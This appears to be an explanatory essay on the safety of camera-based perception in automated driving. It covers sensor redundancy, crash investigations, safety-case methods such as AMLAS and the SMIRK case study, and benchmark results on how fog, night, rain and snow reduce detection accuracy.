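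Lidar helped less in fog on a second dataset. Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pretrained Backbones Transfer to Physical Sensors?*, tested object detectors on SeeThroughFog, a collection of road scenes in real bad weather. In dense fog, their two best models had average precisions of 66.9 and 68.1 out of 100 with an ordinary camera. Adding lidar left the first score unchanged and lowered the second to 66.7, while adding a near-infrared camera raised them to 71.9 and 74.5. In snow and rain, lidar helped by only one to two points. The most useful second sensor in this fog was another kind of camera, so these results support adding a sensor, but not necessarily lidar.

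Both datasets score positions in the image, not in metres. A model that outlines a car perfectly but puts it ten metres too far away loses no points, so these tests don't measure the main advantage of lidar and radar. The scores also depend on the quality of the labels. One camera-only network scored 58.0 against the MUSES labels made from camera images alone, but 46.9 against the revised labels. A maker that labelled and tested only with camera images would overlook many of the camera's misses.

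### Disagreement, cost and crashes

Arithmetic partly answers Musk's question about which sensor wins when they disagree. Suppose each of two independent channels misses one obstacle in 1,000 and reports a phantom obstacle on one empty stretch of road in 1,000. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes needlessly on about one empty stretch in 500. If it brakes only when both agree, it brakes needlessly on one empty stretch in a million but misses about one obstacle in 500. With three independent channels and a majority vote, both error rates fall to about three in a million. A designer with two channels must therefore trade missed obstacles against needless braking, and a third channel largely removes that trade-off, provided that the three share few causes of failure.

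Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, agree that redundancy alone does not show which channel is right. Their test vehicle runs several different perception networks side by side and excludes any whose output deviates too far from the rest. A separate monitor checks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to a simple program that groups lidar points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. That program was not trained on labelled data, so it cannot share the networks' labelling errors. However, it relies on lidar, which is weaker in fog, and it helps only if the monitor detects the unfamiliar object.

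Cost is a stronger objection for private cars than for robotaxis, which can spread the price of extra sensors over many paid trips. Mobileye's leaders took this objection seriously early on. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) warned that solutions with runaway costs would not scale to millions of cars. As a compromise, Mobileye sells the camera channel alone for driver assistance, where a human supervises, and adds radar and lidar for driverless operation. Fusion also takes computing power. DGFusion processed about seven frames a second on a workstation graphics card, while the MUSES camera recorded 30, so a car would need faster software or more powerful hardware.

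Cars with several sensors have also crashed. In March 2018, an Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, which it needed to predict her path. About a week after the crash, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, wrote in *When it comes to AV safety experience counts* that even detecting and classifying objects remained a challenging task.

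In December 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other while a tow truck was pulling it backwards at an angle. Waymo said its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement. The sensors had registered the pickup both times, and the error came later, in software that all the sensors shared. These crashes suggest that extra sensors are not sufficient for safety, but they do not show that cameras alone would have done as well.

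Mobileye, too, asks for more than a low failure rate. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require a system to go at least as long between failures as human drivers do. They also want the developer to eliminate unreasonable risks and to be open about which risks it considers unreasonable.

### A comparison on the road

Crash rates for Waymo and Tesla cannot settle whether cameras are enough, because the companies use different software on different streets, and humans supervised the cars for most of Tesla's distance. Scores on recorded scenes cannot settle it either. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied artificial disturbances such as fog, glare and noise to recorded data, and then to the live sensors of a Volkswagen on a 450-metre street. Some camera disturbances that looked mild on the recordings still made the car leave its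 lane or would have led to a collision. For lidar, the number of lost detections poorly predicted which disturbances would cause driving failures. The camera and lidar tests used different driving programs, so they do not show which sensor is better.

A more informative test would use one fleet in which every car carries both channels and processes them separately. The operator would log each pedestrian or vehicle that either channel missed, using human review and later frames, taken when the car was closer, to establish what was there. Suppose the fleet recorded 100,000 encounters and each channel missed 100 of them. If the misses were independent, both channels would probably never miss the same encounter. If a tenth of each channel's misses had a cause shared with the other, both would miss about ten of the same encounters. Separate counts for night, fog, rain and snow would show where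 a second channel helps and where it fails along with the cameras.

To test whether the second channel prevents crashes, the operator would also have to vary what controls the car. It could randomly assign otherwise identical cars to drive with cameras alone or with both channels, in the same places and weather, and compare collisions and needless braking. Trained safety drivers would have to supervise at first, and the operator would have to work out what each car would have done if they had not intervened. The camera-only cars would also need software trained for cameras alone, because switching off the lidar in a system built to use both would put them at an unfair disadvantage.

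## The view that the vision model needs its own safety argument

A network can give the right answer for a bad reason. Counting how often a camera channel misses pedestrians, alone or beside a radar, does not show why it detects the others. Abrecht and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch cite an experiment in which a network mistook a monkey for a person after researchers pasted a guitar onto the photograph. The network had apparently learned to associate guitars with people. Ordinary photographs would not have exposed this, because the guitars in them are held by people. Similarly, a pedestrian detector that relies partly on pavements and zebra crossings would do well in town but might miss someone walking along a motorway.

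Supporters of a safety case for the vision model say the developer must also justify the training data and training method, and show where the network stops working. They still want driving tests, and often a second sensor, but as evidence within a larger argument.

### Breaking one claim into several

*Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving* (Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann, 2017) outlines a safety argument specifically for a camera network that detects objects for a self-driving car's collision avoidance. Engineers usually check safety-critical software by reviewing the code and checking that tests run every part of it. These checks reveal little about a neural network, because its behaviour depends on large matrices of learned numbers.

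The safety argument begins with the claim that the remaining risk from the detector's inadequacies is acceptable. To make this testable, the developer writes a requirement with four numbers: the distance from which the network must locate people, the sideways accuracy, the share of people it may miss and the rate of false detections. The numbers can vary with the car's speed. They rest on assumptions that the developer has to state, for example that the camera has enough resolution to show a person at 100 metres.

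The developer then supports the main claim with five narrower ones:

- The training data reflect the conditions in which the car will drive.
- The network copes when those conditions change over time.
- It behaves consistently across critical situations.
- It works the same way on the car's computer as it did in training.
- It keeps working when the maker changes the system around it.

The last claim covers changes that a driving test of a single car would not reveal. If a maker puts the same network into a taller car, the camera sits higher, and the earlier test results may no longer apply. Burton and his co-authors did not think developers could drive enough test hours to establish safety. But they admitted that much of the evidence their argument needed would require new verification techniques, which would first have to be shown to work.

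### Fourteen sources of weakness

A developer who argues that a network's weaknesses are under control needs a list of what could cause them. Another Bosch team, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, named nine "safety concerns". Abrecht and colleagues later expanded the list to fourteen, in four groups:

| Where the concern arises | Concerns |
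|---|---|
| The open world | Nobody can describe the operational design domain in full; data cover it incompletely; it changes over time |
| The data | Test data overlap with training data; labels are poor; data are biased; development images differ from those in the car |
| The network | Training choices have side effects; confidence is unreliable; small changes in the image change the output; people cannot follow its reasoning |
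| The evaluation | Intended, specified and learned behaviour differ; scores ignore safety; outputs in rare cases are unknown |

Electric scooters are an example of how road traffic can change after a network is trained. A network trained before they became common would generally label a rider as a pedestrian. If the planner assigns pedestrians a walking pace of 5 km/h, it predicts that the rider will move 2.8 metres in the next two seconds. At 20 km/h, the rider covers 11 metres and may end up in front of the car. In the terms of ISO 21448, the weakness is the lack of scooters in the training data, the triggering condition is a rider approaching the road, the wrong output is the label "pedestrian", and the hazard is a car that does not slow down. A tracker that measures the rider's actual speed could prevent this hazard even if the label is wrong.

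Sensitivity to small changes in the image can also cause a similar hazard. Abrecht and colleagues note that a network may detect an object only sporadically even though little changes from one video frame to the next. Suppose a woman walks past a patterned shop window and steps into the road, and the network's confidence score for her keeps moving above and below the detection threshold. A tracker that requires three detections in a row may never confirm her, so the planner does not brake. More pictures of scooters would not fix this, but the developer might train the network to give steadier outputs or make the tracker more tolerant of missed detections.

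Some concerns are about testing mistakes that hide a network's weaknesses rather than cause them. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a developer who splits them between the training and test data will test the network on scenes it has practically seen before. The street-scene dataset Cityscapes avoids this by keeping all the images from each city in the same set. Willers and colleagues add that a team can overestimate its network by adjusting it until it passes the same test set.

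Abrecht and colleagues point out that two networks can score equally well on the measure used in training and still have completely different weaknesses. This is probably the best reason not to rely on scores alone. In *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, Agarwal, Dorociak and Rettberg likewise argue that overall accuracy is not enough and that developers must examine what causes a network to deviate from its intended function.

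### What the standards require

ISO 21448 sets out a process for finding and reducing such weaknesses. The developer works out which situations could be hazardous, looks for triggering conditions, and changes the system if the risk is too high. Engineers then test the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. The developer must show that the remaining risk is acceptable and keep monitoring the cars after sale. The standard largely leaves the developer to decide how to collect the evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

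ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI components. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the developer first builds a safety argument and sets safety requirements for the AI system, then manages data and develops the model, and repeats these steps as results come in. The requirements draw on the AI's required function, a definition of its possible inputs, safety analyses and weaknesses found in use. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of battery monitoring, begins with an additional step, deciding which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need ISO/PAS 8800.

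UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, attaches measurable safety indicators to individual parts of the wider safety argument, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). ISO/TS 5083, a 2025 technical specification, covers the design, verification and validation of complete automated driving systems.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) identifies a gap in ISO/PAS 8800, which assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been converted into error rates for the AI component. This has not been done for Level 3 systems. Suppose an authority would accept one serious collision with a pedestrian per 100 million km. To turn this into a permitted miss rate, the developer must estimate how often people step into the road, how many frames the detector gets, whether its misses tend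 to occur in consecutive frames, and how often late braking still prevents injury. If any of these estimates is wrong, the car can exceed the accepted collision rate even when the detector meets its requirement.

### AMLAS in six stages

The University of York's method for assuring machine-learned components, AMLAS, gives developers a more detailed procedure. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages, which a team can repeat as it finds problems:

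1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the car's safety requirements the network must help to meet. For example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct position. Redundancy from components without machine learning can reduce what the network has to achieve. So can a human supervisor, but the team must allow for people who trust automation too much.
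2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates this task into quantities it can measure, such as boxes no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. It must consider how much harm each error could do. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.
3. **Data management.** The team specifies what the data must contain and assembles separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
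4. **Model learning.** Engineers train the network and check it on the internal test data.
5. **Model verification.** The team tests the network on the verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the network in the complete system and test them together.

Each stage ends with a written argument. Together with the supporting evidence, these arguments form the safety case for the component.

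The third stage matters so much because the training data largely replace a conventional software specification. Hawkins and colleagues want data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For a car, relevance can mean that every picture is taken from a realistic camera position rather than from the air. Completeness can mean having pictures from all times of day, including rural roads lit by headlights and streets lit by lamps. Accuracy includes a rule for where to mark a partly hidden pedestrian. The guidance cites a medical study in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

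An authority could examine such a data specification before the car drives. If the data contain no wheelchair users, an examiner can see immediately that they are missing, whereas a test drive might never pass one. But a good dataset does not guarantee that the network has learned the right thing, so the developer still needs the later stages. AMLAS also assumes that the safety requirements handed down from the car as a whole are correct. The developer has to prove this elsewhere, so AMLAS does not close the gap in ISO/PAS 8800 either.

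### SMIRK, a published safety case

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. The Swedish team published the software, the data and the complete safety case, which contains 34 required items of documentation, data and results.

SMIRK's radar first detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A detection network called YOLOv5 then looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes both checks, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can. The team considered needless braking a serious hazard because the driver could not counteract it, whereas the driver could still brake for a pedestrian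 the system missed.

The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings and no other traffic. The sun is overhead, the weather is clear and the sensors are clean. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

Twenty data requirements specify what the images must show, including every type of pedestrian in the domain, every angle from which the camera could see an upright person, and distances from 10 to 100 metres. The team took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and recorded each in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. It also recorded cones, cubes and other simple shapes, for which the car should not brake. The developers trained the network on three of the figures, all adults. They kept a businesswoman,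 a child and a male road worker for the final verification, which engineers from another company carried out.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
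| Five-frame sequences within 80 m with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK also had to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the safety case depends on the second network, which detects out-of-distribution objects. This network compresses the part of the image around the detected object to about a thirtieth of its size and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is good only for objects like those the network was trained on. If it differs too much from the original, SMIRK rejects the object and ignores it from then on.

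The check rejected all the simple shapes, but it also rejected people. Misses within 50 metres rose from 165 images to 2,927. The published counts show that the road worker accounted for 92% of the increase. His total rose from 54 to 2,600, while the businesswoman's rose only from 74 to 87. No road worker appeared in the development data, so the check probably treated his work clothes as a sign that he was not a pedestrian. The overall miss rate of 3.2% is well below the 7% limit, so this weakness could go unnoticed without separate results for different groups of pedestrians, which is a good reason to require them.

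The misses also came in runs, which are harder for a tracker to bridge. With the check on, the system missed about 2% of pedestrian images within 80 metres. If those misses were spread at random, about 0.4% of five-frame sequences would contain two or more (10 possible pairs of frames × 0.02² = 0.004). The actual figure was 2.3%.

The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25, including four with the road worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, a woman 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which hit her at almost that speed. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres ahead, and the car slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before the impact. In both cases, the vision model had detected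 the pedestrian in time to meet its requirements. A sound safety argument for the network is therefore not enough to show that the car will avoid people, so the whole car still needs to be tested.

Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Almost nothing except the clouds varies in the simulated scenes, and they contain only what the team added, so the network has seen very few of the things that a real detector might mistake for a person. All pedestrians have the same radar signature. The labels come from the simulator and are exact, whereas human labellers make mistakes. The detector also does worse with people at the edge of the picture and with distant children. The check for unfamiliar objects is so unreliable at close range that the team switched it off below 10 metres. They expect that moving to a real car would change data management and deployment the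 most.

### An industry tries to agree

Germany's car industry attempted something similar on a larger scale in the project KI Absicherung ("safeguarding AI"), which ran from July 2019 to June 2022 with a budget of €41 million. Its 24 partners, including Volkswagen, BMW, Bosch and Continental, wanted a common method for arguing that an AI function is safe, and used pedestrian detection as their example. *Assurance Methodology for In-vehicle AI* (Blank, Hüger and colleagues, 2022) describes the method as identifying a network's inadequacies, making them measurable and then reducing them. The partners used the Bosch list of concerns to organise this work.

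*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), a set of Continental slides that uses the project as background, gives an example of evidence that driving tests cannot provide. Researchers identify how a network represents heads internally. When the network treats part of a new image as a head, they check whether it also classifies that part as belonging to a person. If it often fails to, it has not learned how heads and people are related, even if its detection score is good.

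Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* reported at the end of the project that the partners had reached an industry consensus on the method and would pass their results to the committee working on ISO/PAS 8800. The institute did not report that the method had shown any particular detector to be safe enough for the road. Another partner, Fraunhofer IKS, emphasised that the safety argument should openly show the remaining risks where a network cannot always meet its requirements.

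Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering* describes a later German project that again develops a safety argument for pedestrian detection, and lists the limited traceability of AI decisions and the linking of different safety standards among the open problems. In a doctoral thesis, Feifel (2025) still calls camera-based pedestrian detection a challenging milestone for automated driving. The industry agrees more on how to structure the safety argument than on how much evidence is enough.

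### Nobody can fully specify a pedestrian

Willers and colleagues concede that no developer can specify every way a pedestrian can look to a camera; if one could, a conventional program could do the job. Hawkins and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people want from a component and what its written requirements contain. SMIRK's requirement to include every type of pedestrian was achievable because the simulator's catalogue contained so few. No such catalogue exists for a real street, where people carry ladders, wear costumes and push prams.

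Supporters of the safety case can reply that driving tests have the same problem, because someone has to choose the test scenarios without a complete list of what might happen. A safety case at least requires the developer to write down which people and conditions the data cover, and to explain why the rest pose an acceptable risk. Burton, in *Zen and the art of safety assurance for machine learning*, accepts that no argument made before sale can be perfect. He wants developers to keep monitoring performance on the road to find new weaknesses and check the assumptions in the original argument. This is reasonable for driver assistance, where a human can correct some of the errors found this way. For a driverless car, an authority would still have to decide how many undiscovered weaknesses it can accept when the car first goes into service.

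### Arguments written to fit the evidence

A developer who writes its own safety case has an interest in reaching a favourable conclusion, and SMIRK's developers had considerable freedom in setting several of its figures. They took the requirement of 93% accuracy from an example in the AMLAS guidance, not from a calculation of acceptable risk, although they later checked in simulation that it was adequate. They also set the confidence threshold so that the detector would meet the limit on false detections in the development data. This is normal practice as long as somebody then tests the detector on fresh data, as the SMIRK team did.

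The limit on repeated misses is harder to defend. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the system must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. That allows failures in 1% of sequences. SMIRK failed in 2.3%, which violates the requirement as written, but the results count this as a pass because they use a limit of 3%. The change may be a mistake, but it affects one of the requirements most closely tied to safety, and the safety case concludes that every requirement was met.

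Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because the team published everything. Companies have reasons to be less open. Although SMIRK existed only in a simulator, its industrial partners were so concerned about liability that the team removed most of the information about who had contributed what. An authority would therefore need access to the full safety case and people who can check it. The review could take a lot of work. SMIRK's safety case was large even though it covered only one pedestrian on an empty road, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that argument templates that engineers must fill in and validate by hand may not scale to large systems with many learned components.

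Some safeguards would make it harder to fit the argument to the evidence. The developer could register its limits with the authority before testing, and the authority could keep the verification data to itself. Schwalbe also lists questions that an examiner can ask about any piece of evidence, including whether the method measures what it should, whether it is known to work, and whether the test data are representative. SMIRK's verification set is weak by the last criterion, despite its size. Its 208,884 images show only three people, so they provide little information about how the detector would respond to anyone else.

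### End-to-end models leave fewer parts to argue about

These methods work best when the network has a narrow task with a measurable output, such as drawing boxes around people. Burton and his co-authors acknowledged in 2017 that a network that steers directly from sensor data would need more abstract requirements, such as "avoid collisions with other vehicles", and that measurable criteria would be much harder to formulate. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for networks trained on labelled data before deployment, especially for classification. Abrecht and colleagues say that end-to-end systems raise challenges beyond those they list.

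*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) constructs a safety argument about the danger that a slow response from a car's language model delays steering. It finds the existing solutions in ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 incomplete.

Much of the argument still applies without a separate vision model. The authority can still ask the developer of an end-to-end car whether the training data cover the intended roads, whether test drives have leaked into the training set, and whether the network works with a different camera or mounting height. But the developer can no longer offer a miss rate for pedestrians that connects a perception error to the car's failure to brake. The authority would have to rely more on driving tests for that part of the argument, and the developer would have to show that those tests include the people and conditions its training data cover poorly.

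## How far weather, glare and darkness reduce accuracy

Most training datasets contain few images of bad weather. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) found that only 1,346 of the 10,000 pixel-labelled images in BDD100K, a large driving dataset, showed fog, night, rain or snow, and only 23 of those showed fog. A network trained mostly on clear days can lose more than half its accuracy when conditions change, although much of that loss is avoidable.

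### What happens to the picture

In fog, droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight towards it. A common model is I = J × t + A × (1 − t), where I is the brightness the camera records, J is the object's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog. The share of the object's light that reaches the camera is t = e<sup>−βd</sup>, where d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. At β = 0.02 per metre, 55% of the light from a pedestrian 30 metres away reaches the camera, but only 14% from one at 100 metres. Distant pedestrians, who already appear smallest in the image, therefore also lose the most contrast.

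Rain leaves drops on the windscreen and makes surfaces shine. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, note that a wet pavement can look like a road, and that snow makes pavements hard to tell from open ground. A low sun saturates part of the sensor, which erases all detail there, and light scattered inside the lens lowers contrast elsewhere. Dirt blocks part of the view completely. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, notes that a small blocked area can hide a pedestrian while most of the image remains usable.

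At night, the sensor collects so little light that random noise hides fine detail, and street lamps and headlights light the scene unevenly. The camera may also expose each frame for longer, which adds motion blur. If a car turns at 20 degrees a second and its camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an exposure of 1/30 of a second, the scene smears sideways by about 12 pixels. A pedestrian half a metre wide at 30 metres is only about 17 pixels wide in that image.

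People can often still recognise a scene in pictures degraded by weather, glare or darkness. Networks do worse partly because they rely heavily on texture, which weather changes more than shape. How much a picture changes is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, found that fog and extra brightness alter every pixel but leave edges and local patterns in place, whereas scattered black and white pixels change little of the picture but badly disrupt detection.

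### Fifteen corruptions at five strengths

Michaelis and colleagues adapted a test that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich had designed for networks that classify whole images. It uses software to spoil ordinary test images in 15 ways:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital effects:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.

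The tester scores the detector on the clean images, then applies each of the 15 corruptions at five strengths and scores it again. The objects have not moved, so the original labels still apply. With the 500 validation images of Cityscapes, this makes 75 corrupted versions of the set, or 37,500 images. The developer must not train the detector on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well the detector handles disturbances that were not in its training data.

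The mean performance under corruption is the average of the 75 scores:

mPC = (1/15) Σ<sub>c</sub> (1/5) Σ<sub>s</sub> P<sub>c,s</sub>

Here P<sub>c,s</sub> is the score under corruption c at strength s. Dividing mPC by the clean score gives the relative performance, rPC = mPC / P<sub>clean</sub>. If a detector scores 40 on clean images and averages 20 over the 75 corrupted versions, its rPC is 50%.

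In 2019, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, had an average precision of 36.4 out of 100 on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2 on the corrupted ones, so it kept about 33% of its score (its rPC). These scores are averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, a stricter measure than using 0.5 alone. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with simpler scenes, the detector kept 60% of its score. Michaelis and colleagues mention the many small objects in street scenes, which probably explain part of the difference.

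A detector can have a higher rPC, the ratio of its score on corrupted images to its score on clean ones, and still score lower on both. One version of the detector, trained only on artificially repainted images, had an rPC of 51.5%, with scores of 28.5 on clean images and 14.7 on corrupted ones. Another version, trained on both ordinary and repainted images, had a lower rPC of 47.4% but higher scores of 36.3 and 17.2.

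An average over 15 corruptions can also hide a complete failure under one of them. If a car must drive in snow, a good score on pixelated images doesn't make up for a bad score in snow. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) therefore reports each model's lowest score under any corruption at a given strength.

### Newer networks

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* evaluates 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors, mostly on everyday photographs. Accuracy on clean images has risen faster than resistance to corruption. Segmentation models did better when their backbone, the part that turns pixels into features, was a transformer rather than a convolutional network. A transformer can relate distant parts of an image directly, while a convolutional network builds up from small neighbourhoods. InternImage was the most resistant of the segmentation models, but it still lost a lot of accuracy on corrupted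 images.

For street scenes, *LiDSeg* (Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues, 2026) reports mean intersection over union on Foggy Cityscapes, which adds simulated fog to the Cityscapes images. Dense fog here means a density of 0.02, as in the example above.

| Segmentation model | Clear | Light fog | Dense fog | Loss from clear to dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet-23s | 77.8 | 66.1 | 56.1 | 21.7 |
| SegFormer | 81.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 | 18.7 |
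| Mask2Former | 83.5 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 12.7 |
| FreD-ViT | 82.8 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 8.0 |
| LiDSeg, smallest version | 76.7 | 76.3 | 74.2 | 2.5 |

The first three are general-purpose models, while the last two have special features for bad weather. In the same dense fog, Mask2Former kept 85% of its score and the 2019 detector kept 51%, though segmentation and detection scores are not directly comparable.

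Developers increasingly start from large backbones pretrained on huge collections of web images, which helps but does not prevent all errors in bad weather. Li and colleagues' baseline network, which used the DINOv3 backbone, still confused sky with road in fog and snow. The choice of pretraining matters too. In *ActiveSAM* (2026), methods built on SAM 3, a general segmentation model, did far better under four severe corruptions than methods built on CLIP, which learned from pictures and captions. Under strong Gaussian noise, the CLIP-based methods averaged less than 20 out of 100. These were not driving images, so the result is only a reason not to assume that all large backbones are equally robust.

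The ranking of end-to-end driving models can also change when image quality drops. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) compared three published models on a driving benchmark. ReCogDrive came first on clean images but last under heavy blur, and WAM-Flow came last when images had a quarter of their normal brightness. An authority that compared the models only on clean images could pick the wrong one for a dark road.

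### Real fog, night, rain and snow

The ACDC dataset contains images of real, not simulated, bad weather and darkness. Sakaridis and colleagues drove around Switzerland and selected 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night, keeping only stretches where the condition was intense. They drove the same routes again on clear days and used GPS to match each image to a clear one of the same place. Annotators first labelled what they could identify in the bad image, then used the clear image and the surrounding video to fill in the rest, so a pavement hidden by snow could still be labelled correctly. The researchers withhold the labels of 2,000 test images so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

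| Model and training | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRNet, clear Cityscapes images only (2021) | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| RefineNet, clear Cityscapes images only (2021) | 46.4 | 29.0 | 52.6 | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| HRNet, labelled ACDC images (2021) | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| LiDSeg, artificial fog, then labelled ACDC images (2026) | 74.0 | 64.6 | 78.6 | 77.2 | 75.1 |

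HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 45 points lower on ACDC. Some of that drop came from a different camera and different towns. Training HRNet on 1,600 labelled ACDC images recovered about 40 of the points, so most of the information was still in the images, but the network trained on clear weather had not learned to use it. Training on both datasets together gave 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so adding bad-weather images did not reduce accuracy in clear weather.

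In Leta and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best score with ACDC labels is 78.4, from a very large model called ViT-Adapter. That is only 3.4 points above HRNet's score in 2021. *WeatherSeg* (2026) reports 83.7, but it describes 251 images as one sixteenth of its labelled data. That implies about 4,000 labelled images, whereas the official training set has 1,600, so this score should not be compared with the others.

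Methods that learn from unlabelled ACDC images have improved much faster than methods trained with labels. The best of eight such methods scored 45.7 in 2021. Li and colleagues reached 75.7 in 2026, about the same as HRNet had achieved with labels.

Night remains the hardest condition. Leta and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to correct for fog, rain and snow because they change an image's colour channels in similar ways, with a correlation above 0.8 between channels. At night the correlation is only about 0.5, and there is less fine detail to recover.

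The averages also don't show how accuracy differs between classes. One 2021 model, trained and tested separately in each condition, scored 53.5 for people in fog but 78.2 in snow, probably because fog hides distant pedestrians. Its scores for roads and pavements were lowest in snow. An authority would most want the score for people in the worst weather in which the car may drive, which a maker doesn't provide by quoting a single bad-weather score.

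Good results on one set of bad-weather images may not carry over to another. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation*, a 2026 entry in a segmentation challenge, scored 59.9 on the final test and identified the gap between validation and test scores as the central problem. Careful training, including balanced sampling of scenes, narrowed that gap more than larger networks did.

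### Does artificial weather predict real failure?

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares how segmentation models trained on Cityscapes scored on the 15 artificial corruptions at medium strength and on the real images in ACDC. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the artificial corruptions predicted scores on ACDC perfectly, and 0 would mean that they did not help to predict them.

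| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between models that the artificial test accounts for: 75% for snow, 58% for the overall average, 12% for fog and 7% for night. The low figure for night is to be expected because the standard brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The artificial tests are therefore useful for choosing between models in general, but a developer who wants to know which model performs best at night needs pictures taken at night.

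A high correlation also doesn't mean that a model will lose the same number of points in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues trained their detector on clear-weather BDD100K images and tested it on other images, where its average precision was 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. But many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads, and the rainy images selected for ACDC were much harder. A figure for accuracy in rain therefore means little unless the tester reports how much rain there was.

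### Disturbing the cameras of a moving car

Accuracy scores on images do not measure how well a car drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues, whose Volkswagen tests are described in the comparison of sensors, applied 41 camera disturbances and 31 lidar disturbances. In the camera tests, a small end-to-end network computed the steering from the images. The team first measured how much each disturbance changed the steering on recorded images. It then checked whether the car's computer could apply the disturbance within 33 milliseconds, the time between frames. Finally, it altered the live images while the car drove at 20 km/h, starting with the disturbance at full strength and reducing it after each failure.

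Five camera disturbances were too slow for the live test, including artificial rain and fog, so the experiment says nothing about driving in fog. The published outcomes show that 15 of the other 36 ended the run at full strength:

- **Snowflakes** made the steering swing so violently that the car could not start properly at any but the lowest strength.
- **Sun glare** made the car turn too little in a bend at the three highest strengths, after about half the route.
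- **False colours** led to collisions at the three highest strengths.
- **JPEG compression** made it turn too sharply at the three highest strengths.

On the recordings, artificial raindrops changed the steering more than twice as much as JPEG compression did, yet the car completed the route with the raindrops at full strength. Across all camera disturbances, the rank correlation between error on the recordings and failure on the road was 0.56. None of the five worst cases on the recordings was among the five worst on the road. A small error may do no harm on a straight road but push the car towards a parked car in a bend.

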